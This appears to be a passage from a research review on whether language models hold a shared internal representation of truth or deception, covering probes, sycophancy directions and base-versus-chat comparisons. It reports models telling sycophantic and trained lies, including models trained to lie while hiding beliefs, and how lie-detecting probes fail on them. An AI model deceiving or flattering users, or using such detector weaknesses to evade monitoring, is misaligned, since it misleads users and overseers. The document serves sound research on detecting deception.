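Rerouting, a local patch and test recognition all predict that the truth signal stays the same, so supporting any of them requires showing that the signal did not change. A non-significant result can't show this, because a small or noisy study can miss a real change. Ravulapalli and Chadha saw a model's accuracy fall from 0.59 to 0.51 during training on code while a refitted probe showed no significant trend, and they warn against concluding that the information stayed constant. They had only five checkpoints, and with that few, a rank correlation reaches the usual 5% threshold only if the probe's score moves in the same direction at every step.

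The alternative is an equivalence test. Before looking at the results, the researcher sets a margin, which is the largest change that would be too small to matter. The two checkpoints count as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies inside that margin. A noisy study has a wide interval, so it fails this test, even though it would easily have found "no significant change".

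The margin should be based on the change in AUROC that the rival explanation predicts. In the toy model, a stronger signal can turn the lie into an honest answer only if $t$ rises above 2, which raises the AUROC from 0.76 to at least 0.92. A margin of 0.05 is far smaller than that increase. Passing the test would rule out a stronger signal as the whole explanation, but not as a small part of it.

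*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* set such a margin in advance, at 0.05 AUROC either way. After honesty training, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.008 in Mistral and by 0.026 in Gemma. Both changes are inside the margin, but the test also needs a confidence interval for the change itself, which the paper doesn't give. It reports instead that the confidence intervals of the trained, sham and original models overlap, which is a version of "no significant difference".

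By a rough calculation, an AUROC near 0.67 is uncertain by about 0.07 in either direction with the test set the paper describes, which has 100 true and 100 false statements. The change in AUROC is less uncertain because both models are tested on the same statements. Even if the two estimates correlate at 0.9, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −0.06 to +0.01 for Gemma, slightly beyond the margin, and from about −0.03 to +0.02 for Mistral, which is inside it. The claim that the signal stayed about the same is therefore fairly well supported for Mistral but still open for Gemma.

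## Whether models have one shared representation of truth or deception

Honesty training can change a shared representation of truth or deception only if the model has one. Most of the evidence comes from studies of single models, with no retraining between measurements. It suggests that a model uses much of the same machinery to detect different false factual statements. The evidence that a single deception signal underlies every kind of lie is much weaker.

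Early results suggested that models represent truth or honesty along a single direction. *Representation Engineering* extracted a direction for honesty in 2023. The same year, Marks and Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* that one direction separates simple true statements from false ones, such as claims about which country a city is in. But Levinstein and Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024) that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) traced such failures to a second dimension, which represents whether a statement is affirmative or negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can mix the two dimensions and then misclassify negated statements.

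That explained negation but not the wider disagreement, which *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reviews. Some researchers found that truth probes generalized to strategic deception, while others found that the truth directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests this more widely, using five types of true and false statements: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (Paris is the capital of France), logical (if a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c), fictional (Peter Pan can fly) and ethical, where the model says whether an action is wrong.

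The researchers added two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions plainly, then asked them again after a user with an impressive biography had stated a preferred answer. They counted a lie when the model switched to the user's answer, which it did 8.5% of the time. For expectation-inverted lies, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user then expects falsehoods, they counted the true statements as lies.

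Probes trained on any one of the five truth types worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. The same probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, barely better than chance. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. A score that far below chance is expected, because the true statements in its training data were labeled "lie".

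A probe trained on all the domains together worked in all of them. The researchers conclude that general truth directions exist and that the single-domain probes missed them.

They also compared the probes' directions. Plain cosines were near zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs whose probes transferred almost perfectly. The Mahalanobis cosine predicted transfer far better. In simulations where the researchers knew the right answer, its $R^2$ never fell below 0.95, while the plain cosine's fell as low as 0.01. Earlier reports of truth directions at right angles may therefore reflect the measure more than the models. But since the Mahalanobis cosine is just the correlation between two probes' scores, it can't explain why a probe for facts fails on sycophancy.

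### Why failed transfer settles little

A probe can fail to transfer even when a general signal exists, because training gives the most weight to whatever best separates the training examples. Suppose three numbers in the activation help distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones, each with noise of standard deviation 1. The first is a general signal, which averages 1 higher for honest statements in every domain. The second averages 3 higher, but only in factual questions. The third also averages 3 higher, but only in sycophancy.

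A difference-in-means probe trained on facts has weights $w = (1, 3, 0)$. If $\delta$ is the vector of average differences in the test domain, the probe's score is

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{2}\,|w|}\right).$$

On facts, $\delta = (1, 3, 0)$ and the score is 0.99. On sycophancy, $\delta = (1, 0, 3)$, so $w \cdot \delta$ is only 1 and the score falls to 0.59. The general signal alone would have scored 0.76 in both domains. The probe scores lower than that on sycophancy because it gives three times as much weight to a number that is pure noise there as it gives to the general signal.

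A joint probe's success is also weak evidence of a shared representation. A probe trained on equal amounts of data from both domains has weights $(1, 1.5, 1.5)$. The table shows this probe's results if the general signal is then missing from the model.

| Probe trained on | Facts, with general signal | Sycophancy, with general signal | Facts, without it | Sycophancy, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
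| Facts only | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Facts and sycophancy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The joint probe does almost as well without any shared signal, because it can add up two unrelated signals. A better test is to train the probe on many domains and test it on a new one. As the number of training domains grows, the domain-specific weights shrink while the general weight stays the same. The toy probe scores 0.69 on a new domain after training on nine domains, and 0.74 after training on forty. Without a general signal, it scores 0.50 regardless of the number of training domains.

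Tests of whether probes transfer between datasets mostly favour some shared signal. Liu and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred reliably. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that open models told in several settings. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on all but one dataset averaged about 0.92 on the one left out, but only when the average excluded a difficult dataset in which models deny having hazardous knowledge.

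Variety in the training data does not always help. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three, and tested them on four Liars' Bench datasets. The mixture was never the best training set, and no single type of lie was best on all four datasets. This is compatible with the success of the joint probe, which was trained on examples from every domain it was tested on. Three types of lie from one source are also too few for their peculiarities to average out.

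### Erasing truth directions one at a time

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained a probe on all domains, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to nearly 100% on insider-trading lies, and the next few directions also worked across all domains. The researchers then deleted these directions, along with others shared by groups of domains, and trained probes on single domains. Most of these probes still worked well on the domain they were trained on but were close to chance on the others.

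So the models contain some truth information that applies to only one domain. Whether the general directions are single signals inside the model is less clear, since each could be a sum of narrower ones, as in the toy example. The researchers raise this possibility, partly because steering along their general direction slightly worsened the model's preference for correct answers.

In a second experiment, they used LEACE to erase everything that a linear probe could use to recognise one truth type. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own type, but their transfer became uneven, with good scores in some domains and chance-level scores in others. This result fits neither a single direction shared by all types, since erasing it should have damaged every probe, nor a separate direction for each type, since erasing one should have left transfer between the others unchanged.

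The researchers then fitted a model that divides truth information into subspaces, each shared by a particular set of domains. It assigned the most capacity to subspaces shared by three to six domains. The fit penalises total capacity, which favours one subspace serving several domains over several serving one each, so it probably understates domain-specific information. The penalty would also have favoured a single subspace shared by all the domains, but that was not the result. The results therefore best support partial overlap.

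### Shared attention heads

Models might also use the same components for different tasks. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* looks for attention heads that matter in several tasks across twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For sycophancy, it ranks heads by how much their output differs between mistaken and correct users. For factual lying, it ranks them by how much their output differs between true and false statements about different trivia.

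Across the models, between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same for the sycophancy and factual tasks, with a median of 67%. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 matched, compared with about one expected by chance. The overlap stayed at 13 when the factual task was replaced with another that required judging correctness, but fell to 5 when the replacement didn't require that judgement. On seven of the models, the study also compared prompts ordering the model to lie with prompts ordering it to be honest. The top heads for this comparison mostly overlapped less with those for sycophancy, with between 25% and 74% in common.

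Two tasks could use the same heads in different ways, so the study also traced the connections between heads with path patching. Path patching runs the model on two prompts, such as one with a correct user and one with a mistaken user, then copies what one head sends to one later head from the first run into the second. It keeps everything else unchanged and measures how much the answer shifts. Repeating this for each connection gives a profile of the task. In Gemma-2-2B, the profiles for sycophancy and factual lying had a correlation of 0.993 across 275 connections. The profiles for all three tasks, including instructed lying, correlated at 0.97 or higher across the 216 connections they shared. The larger Phi-4 gave similar figures.

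These high correlations can overstate how much is shared. If most connections have almost no effect and a few have large effects, those few can produce a correlation near 1 by themselves. Ranking heads by the effect of patching them, instead of by the size of their output, gave an overlap of 10 out of 15 in Gemma-2-2B but only 3 out of 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, which is above chance but far from one common circuit.

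The sycophancy comparison is between mistaken and correct users, so the overlap shows that similar heads respond to a falsehood whether it comes from a user or stands alone. This is evidence about detecting falsehoods rather than deciding to deceive. Even for detection the evidence is incomplete, because silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but left accuracy on true-or-false questions at about 70%. Evidently, judging bare statements didn't require those heads, or other heads could take over.

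### The same heads, different directions

The study's results on opinions show that two tasks can share components in a model without sharing a direction. The study compared prompts that agree and disagree with contested claims, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza. In five models, many of the same heads ranked near the top for both opinions and factual errors, but the two directions were nearly at right angles, with absolute cosines below 0.14.

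A head adds a vector to the activation, and its rank depends on the length of that vector. Suppose one head adds $(3, 0)$ when a factual claim is false and $(0, 3)$ when the model disagrees with an opinion. Both vectors have length 3, so the head ranks equally high for both tasks, but the cosine between the vectors is zero. Deleting the head would remove both signals, but deleting the first dimension would remove only the factual one. A probe that reads only the first dimension would not detect the disagreement signal. Honesty training could therefore affect both behaviours if it altered the head, but might affect only one if it altered how the model uses one direction.

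For factual errors, the directions were partly aligned. The average cosine similarity between the top 20 heads' outputs for sycophancy and for factual lying ranged from 0.43 to 0.81 across six models, though in most of them at least one head's outputs pointed in opposing directions for the two tasks. A probe trained on cases where the user was mistaken detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

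These figures look inconsistent with the near-chance transfer in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* suggests that fitted probes pick up irrelevant features of each task, while a simple difference in means captures what the tasks share. But its appendix describes the probe that scored 0.83 as a fitted logistic regression, so this can't be the whole explanation. The two studies also read the models at different moments, one at the last token of the prompt, before the model has answered, and the other during the answer, after the model has given in. A model could detect the error in the usual way and then represent its own agreement differently.

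### Splitting sycophancy apart

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) found that models represent different kinds of sycophancy separately. It distinguished sycophantic agreement (echoing a wrong claim), genuine agreement (echoing a right one) and sycophantic praise, using arithmetic and simple facts that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. This fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

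Steering experiments supported the separation. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model agree with more wrong claims but hardly changed how often it agreed with correct ones or praised the user. Steering along each of the other two directions was similarly selective, and the pattern held in smaller Llama and Qwen models.

The gap between the two kinds of agreement doesn't rule out a shared truth signal, and might even be a consequence of one. Suppose an agreement signal $A$ and a truth signal $T$ are at right angles and have equal length. Genuine agreement then lies along $A + T$ and sycophantic agreement along $A - T$. Their dot product is

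$$(A + T)\cdot(A - T) = |A|^2 - |T|^2 = 0,$$

so the two directions are at right angles. In early layers, where the model may not yet have worked out whether the claim is true, only $A$ is present and the cosine is 1. That is roughly the pattern Vennemeyer and colleagues observed. The separation of praise is harder to explain this way. It suggests that training a model to stop endorsing errors may leave its flattery untouched.

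Models seem to differ in whether they represent sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions separately. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) had a user push back after the assistant corrected a false claim or declined to take sides on an opinion, then trained probes to detect when the model gave in. In Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on factual cases scored 0.91 on opinion cases, almost as good as the 0.93 of a probe trained on opinion cases. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding scores were 0.61 and 0.92.

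The steering directions for the two types had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Steering with the other type's direction worked about as well as steering with the matching one in Gemma, but much less well in Llama. Part of the overlap in Gemma could come from the datasets' common format, since both end with the model either abandoning its earlier position or keeping it. Even so, a mechanism shared in one model may not be shared in another, so a study of honesty training needs to check the model it trains.

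Deception more broadly may be similar. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Natarajan et al., 2026) found different representations for different types of deception, though some overlap heavily.

### Probes that read something other than honesty

Truth and deception probes often detect something that merely accompanied honesty in their training data, although all these comparisons assume that they detect truth or deception itself. In a small study, Nyoma (2026, *Rift*) trained probes on lies about geography, science or history, and the probes transferred perfectly between the three subjects. But every lie followed a prompt proposing a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so the probes may have learned to recognise the game, as Nyoma acknowledges.

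von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such cues in eight earlier probes. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and compared the replies with those of the ordinary assistant. Most probes separated the two well. But a system prompt told the model which character to play, so a probe could succeed by reading that prompt alone. The researchers therefore placed true and false answers after the same character prompt, and several probes fell below chance.

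They also built tests in which a false answer has some other property that usually accompanies honesty. In the instruction-following test, the model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]". The table gives some of the AUROC scores for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Probe's training data | Character or assistant prompt | Same character prompt | Truth conflicts with instructions |
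|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after orders to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| The same, with a different classifier and "dishonest" for "untruthful" | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Facts, negations and orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The last probe is the researchers' own. Its training data include questions where the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, so its perfect score on instructions is unsurprising. The same change also helped with the characters, which is a more useful result because they were not in the training data. Other cues probably still affect the probes. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests of specific cues but scored 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

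These findings also cast doubt on the joint probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. In its ordinary data, the user asks for a fact, so a true statement follows the instruction. In its expectation-inverted data, the user asks for a dishonest person's claims, so a false statement follows the instruction, and the study labels that statement honest. A direction that tracks instruction-following would classify both datasets correctly, while one that tracks literal truth would reverse the labels in the inverted data. The sycophancy data fit this explanation less well, but some of what looks like general honesty could be instruction-following.

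The two studies also define lying differently. When a model plays a dishonest character and says something false, von Klinski and colleagues label the statement a lie because it contradicts what the default assistant would say. In the expectation-inverted dataset, the same statement is labeled honest because nobody is misled. No probe can match both sets of labels, so a probe's failure on one of these tests may reflect how that test defines lying. If honesty means saying what the model itself represents as true, the labels used by von Klinski and colleagues are closer to correct.

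### When truth and the expected answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe trained only on honest behaviour can be badly misleading. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials could be detecting either.

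Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to the rival every time. A truth probe fitted to both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the rival trials, so the true value was still present in the activations. A probe fitted only to the ally trials scored 0.006 on the same activations, evidently because it had tracked the model's answer instead of the truth. That low score alone could be mistaken for evidence that the model had learned to hide or invert the truth. The probe fitted to both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples, and the secret value appears explicitly in the prompt, so the result shows only that the information survived, not that the model believed or used it.

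Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts without changing its weights. Probes refitted for each prompt scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rival trials, while one frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both were perfect on ally trials. If the comparison had been between checkpoints instead of prompts, the refitted scores would have looked like a dramatic change in the model.

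### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

Probes can also respond to wording. In the Liars' Bench dataset about hazardous knowledge, a model denies knowing an answer that it gave when not under pressure. Moustafa and colleagues found that most of their probes ranked these lies as more honest than truthful answers in Mistral-Small-24B. Logistic regression scored about 0.14, while a probe trained on the dataset itself reached at least 0.94. They concluded that the model represents denials of hazardous knowledge in the opposite way to direct fabrications.

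A simpler explanation is that a probe's score depends on how it treats denials of knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues report that 125 of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset were such denials. Flagging every one as a lie, without looking at activations, scores 0.916. A probe that associates these denials with lying will therefore score very well, while one that associates them with honesty will score below chance. Cooney and colleagues also found errors in the labels for this benchmark's harm-related lies, which makes both the high and the low scores less reliable.

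To remove differences in wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the answers that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They then tested directions made by contrasting deceptive and honest role-play, comparing each direction's score with the scores of 1,000 random directions. At the middle layer, none of the role-play directions beat the random ones on Llama, so they had been detecting the wording of denials.

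Al Zami and colleagues then built a direction for knowledge. They asked questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could, wrote the same denial after each, and took the difference between the average activations for the two groups. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest answers in two of four models and narrowly in a third. It seems to detect whether the model knows the answer, which determines whether the denial is a lie. But the direction was built with the dataset's own template, and the lies and honest answers still follow different questions.

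### Lies that contradict a verified belief

Testing a probe, even one that ignores all these cues, requires cases in which the model believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 reasoning models to lie, used the models' written reasoning to check that they held the hidden beliefs, and showed that these beliefs carried over to new tasks.

Four kinds of detector got better at detecting prompted lies as model capability increased, across 31 open models with up to a trillion parameters. On the models trained to lie, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a language model that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.

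This is a serious problem for the idea of a single deception direction. The models' beliefs were verified, so the drop is hard to explain by saying they weren't really lying. Models may represent prompted and trained lies differently, or the probes may have been detecting the instruction to lie. Either way, a probe's success on prompted lies is weak evidence that it can detect lies a model learned in training.

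### What a probe must pass before a change in it means anything

Researchers studying honesty training have to test their probe before that training begins. If the probe is meant to represent what admitting an error in biology and admitting a secret goal have in common, it should work on a kind of dishonesty absent from its own training data, in a different format and on a different subject. It should also outperform random directions on the same examples, at the layer where the researchers will later compare checkpoints.

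The examples should separate truth from other things honesty training might change. Obedience is the most obvious candidate, since the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 in *Spilling the Beans* also became less obedient to the developer. The output of a probe that tracks instruction-following could change even if the model's representation of truth stayed the same. Honest models may also admit ignorance more often, which would change the output of a probe that responds to the wording of denials. Prompts where telling the truth means disobeying can reveal the first problem, and lies and honest answers with identical words can reveal the second.

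Some of the test lies should contradict a belief the researchers have verified, and some should come from training instead of a prompt. The researchers should also vary the system prompt while keeping the weights fixed. If that moves the probe's score by 0.2, they can infer almost nothing from a change of 0.1 between checkpoints.

No probe described here has passed all of these tests. The probe by von Klinski and colleagues comes closest, but their main tests cover role-play and three specific cues, not models trained to lie or identically worded denials.

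## Comparisons of public models before and after post-training

Developers of open models often release both a base model, which has only been pretrained to predict text, and a chat model. The chat model has also gone through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests, solve problems and answer truthfully, among many other things. Some also release checkpoints from the stages in between, usually supervised fine-tuning, then DPO or a similar method, then reinforcement learning.

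Researchers can compare public models before and after post-training without training anything themselves, so they can study large models and long training runs. But honesty is only one aim of post-training, which can also make a model less honest, for instance by rewarding agreement with the user. These comparisons therefore can't show that an honesty gain came from a shared mechanism. They can identify which internal features usually persist through heavy retraining, a baseline needed to judge any claim that honesty training changed or preserved a truth direction.

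### Directions for factual truth barely change

Du and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using simple true and false statements on six subjects. They computed a difference-in-means direction from five subjects in the base model and used it to classify statements about the sixth in the chat model. For comparison, they did the same with a direction computed in the chat model. They also steered the chat model by adding each direction to its activations while it labelled statements as true or false. The table gives the results for Llama. The intervention effect measures steering as the share of the available distance that the answer moved.

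| Test subject | Base probe on base model | Chat probe on chat model | Base probe on chat model | Steering chat model, own direction | Steering chat model, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
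| Element symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Science facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

In one model, the base model's probe scored within 4 points of the chat model's own probe on every subject. In Mistral, the largest gap was 4.7 points. The base probe did better at the largest gap in both models, so these gaps don't suggest that its direction had stopped working. Where the base probe did worse, it trailed by at most 2.3 points.

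Steering the chat model with the base model's direction worked about as well as steering it with its own, with a difference of at most 0.04 in Llama and 0.02 in Mistral. Du and colleagues added the directions at their original lengths, so the base directions may have done slightly better only because they were longer.

On cities, accuracy rose from 81% to about 95% with either probe. Improvement with both probes usually suggests a stronger signal, but there was no such improvement on Spanish words or inventors. The paper's probe formula also has no adjustable offset, so a uniform shift in the activations could have raised accuracy without strengthening the signal.

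In another experiment, they copied activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one, to see whether the answer moved towards "true". Copying from the base model into the chat model nearly always worked, but copying from the chat model into the base model often failed. Evidently the chat model still responds to the old representations of facts but also developed new ones during post-training that the base model can't use. Testing only the old direction would miss the new representations.

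### Why the refusal comparison matters

Du and colleagues' results on truth are convincing partly because similar methods did detect a change in refusal. Ablating the base model's refusal direction hardly reduced the chat model's refusals, and adding it also had little effect. The chat version of Llama refused only 8% of harmless requests when the base model's direction was added, compared with all of them when its own was added.

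A model that another team had trained from the same base with supervised fine-tuning alone gave intermediate results. Ablating this model's refusal direction in the chat model cut refusals of harmful requests from nearly 100% to 36%. The measure can therefore detect partial change as well as complete failure.

The contrast is less decisive than it looks because the base model may hardly have had a refusal mechanism. It refused only 21% of harmful requests, and ablating its own refusal direction lowered this only to 17%. The comparison shows that the method can detect a mechanism that post-training largely created. It is less certain that the method would detect a modest strengthening of an existing mechanism, which is a more likely effect of honesty training.

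### Sycophantic lies move away from other falsehoods

The models in that study labelled statements about cities and chemical elements, and they had no reason to lie because nobody pressed them for a particular answer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares base and chat models on sycophantic lies, where the model replaces its own answer with the user's.

The researchers trained probes on ordinary true and false statements in three Llama models and tested them on sycophantic lies. The probes scored an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Probes trained on sycophantic lies also transferred less well to ordinary statements in the chat models, and the directions of the two kinds of probe were less similar.

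If the probe scores follow normal distributions, an AUROC of 0.74 means that honest and sycophantic answers are about 0.9 standard deviations apart on the factual probe. AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.59 correspond to about 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations. Post-training therefore reduced an already weak separation by more than half.

In two Qwen models, the researchers found the same shift only when they penalised large probe weights much more heavily than in their main experiments. There is a case for the heavier penalty, because a lightly penalised probe can fit quirks of its training statements and transfer badly in any model. But if post-training had substantially reorganised the model, the shift should not depend so much on how they trained the probe. Part of the drop could also come from the questions if the researchers built the test dataset separately for each version, because it consists of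 answers that a model changed under pressure, and models change different answers.

The paper goes well beyond the evidence in suggesting that the shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. A factual probe's failure to flag a sycophantic answer doesn't make the model more likely to give one, and newer studies have found conflicting results on whether chat models are generally more sycophantic.

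### How both findings can be true

The two studies measured different things. Du and colleagues tested whether the direction separating true from false statements is the same before and after post-training. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* examined how sycophantic lies relate to that direction in each model. Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B, so a difference in models can't explain why one found stability and the other found change.

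Suppose two numbers in the activation matter, each with noise of standard deviation 1. True statements average 3 higher than false ones on the first number, both before and after post-training. Honest answers differ from sycophantic ones by $(0.9, 3)$ before post-training and by $(0.4, 3)$ afterwards. A factual probe reads only the first number, so its scores on facts are the same at both checkpoints:

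$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.98.$$

On sycophancy, the same probe scores $\Phi(0.9/\sqrt{2}) = 0.74$ before post-training and $\Phi(0.4/\sqrt{2}) = 0.61$ after. A probe trained on sycophantic lies would still detect them almost perfectly at both checkpoints, relying mostly on the second number. The factual direction is unchanged and can still steer factual answers, but sycophantic lies involve it less after post-training.

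A stable factual probe is therefore weak evidence about whether honesty training changed how a model represents lying under pressure. If honesty training did the opposite of what post-training seems to have done to Llama, factual probes would become better at detecting any remaining sycophantic lies.

### A signal that stays while its effect reverses

*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026), a study of automated fact-checking, provides a more detailed example of two directions that persist while the relation between them changes. The study gave models political claims along with a profile of the person posting them. It changed only the poster's job, for example from line cook to accountant, and measured how likely the model was to call the claim false.

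One study examined the internals of OLMo-2 32B, an open model with public checkpoints from four stages of training. The base model was slightly lenient towards posters with lower-status jobs, while the final model was slightly suspicious of them. The effect was less than one percentage point in both models, but it replicated on 400 new claims with predictions fixed in advance.

Probes detected the poster's job with nearly 100% accuracy at every stage, from the base model to the final one. The direction separating lower-status from higher-status jobs also stayed largely the same, with a cosine of 0.69 to 0.76 between the base model and later checkpoints. But steering along it moved the base model's answers towards "true" and the final model's towards "false". These shifts were close in size to the models' actual bias. On the statistical scale the study used, the shift and the bias were about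 0.010 and 0.009 in the base model, and 0.012 and 0.014 in the final model.

AlDahoul and Zaki also compared the status direction with the direction separating false claims from true ones. In the base model's later layers, the cosine between them was −0.24, so a lower-status job moved the activation slightly away from "false". After supervised fine-tuning, the cosine moved close to zero but did not become clearly positive, which explains why the leniency ended but not why the new suspicion appeared. Later layers probably also process the status signal differently.

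This is close to the rerouting explanation of an honesty gain. A probe for the status signal would have found no change, even though the signal's effect on the answer had reversed. Similarly, in Ravulapalli and Chadha's study of code training, described earlier, the model's accuracy fell without a significant trend in the refitted probe. What a probe can read and what the model says can change independently, so neither can be used as a measure of the other.

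AlDahoul and Zaki's work also shows that small changes can easily mislead. Post-training altered some models' reactions to a poster's favourite colour as much as their reactions to jobs. They therefore counted a change in bias only if it exceeded the usual drift in reactions to irrelevant details. Studies of honesty training could use the same safeguard by tracking several directions unrelated to honesty.

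### Sycophancy vectors from early pretraining

Other recent studies track sycophancy itself across stages of training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. They studied four traits: sycophancy, evil, impoliteness and humour. At each checkpoint, they had the model describe how a character with the trait, or its opposite, would act in various situations. The difference between the average activations for the two sets of descriptions gave a "persona vector" for the trait.

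Persona vectors that could steer the model appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and early vectors could still steer the finished chat model. Results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus-8B, whose earliest available checkpoint came 1.4% of the way through training. So at least some of the mechanism for expressing persona traits exists long before post-training.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the same direction persists throughout training, but their cosines support this only loosely. The earliest vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. If the experimenter adds enough of an early vector, its component along the final direction may produce the steering effect alone. Successful steering therefore shows that two directions overlap in a way that affects the model's behavior, but they may still be quite different. Du and colleagues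 provide stronger evidence, because the base model's truth direction steered the chat model as strongly as the chat model's own direction did.

In OLMo-3, the sycophancy vector had less effect after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning, which the paper describes as suppression of the trait. But the paper measures the effect as the steered model's sycophancy score minus the unsteered model's score, so the effect can also shrink if the unsteered score rises.

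### Where sycophancy begins

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this on the public checkpoints of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, using three benchmarks that cover yielding to rebuttals, echoing a user's opinions, and flattering people who ask for advice.

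After supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% as high as after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In OLMo 3, all three scores rose by 2 to 4 points at the DPO stage. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the sycophancy vector lost some of its effect at the same stage, so the model evidently became less responsive to steering without becoming less sycophantic.

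Yang and colleagues also computed a sycophancy direction in each final model and measured how far the training data lay along it. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family came from supervised fine-tuning, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. But high-scoring datasets tended to contain named characters and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track warmth. In all three families, the preferred answers in the preference data lay further along the direction on average than the rejected ones, so preference training may still have pushed the models towards sycophancy, even if it was not the main source.

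In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. They studied 13 checkpoints from five model lines using multiple-choice questions. Some prompts included a claim, such as "I think the answer is B". In other cases, the user objected only after the model had answered.

For claims in the prompt, they measured two quantities from the model's output probabilities. The lead is the log-odds of the model's own answer over the suggested one when there is no suggestion. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if

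$$\text{push} \ge \text{lead}.$$

Suppose a base model's answer has a lead of 1 and a suggestion pushes against it by 1.5, so the model switches. If post-training raises the lead to 6 and the push to 4, the model keeps its answer even though the suggestion now affects it more. Something like this happened in several of the real models. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, and in three of the model lines it also widened the range of pushes several-fold. Counting only switched answers would suggest that these models had become more resistant to influence.

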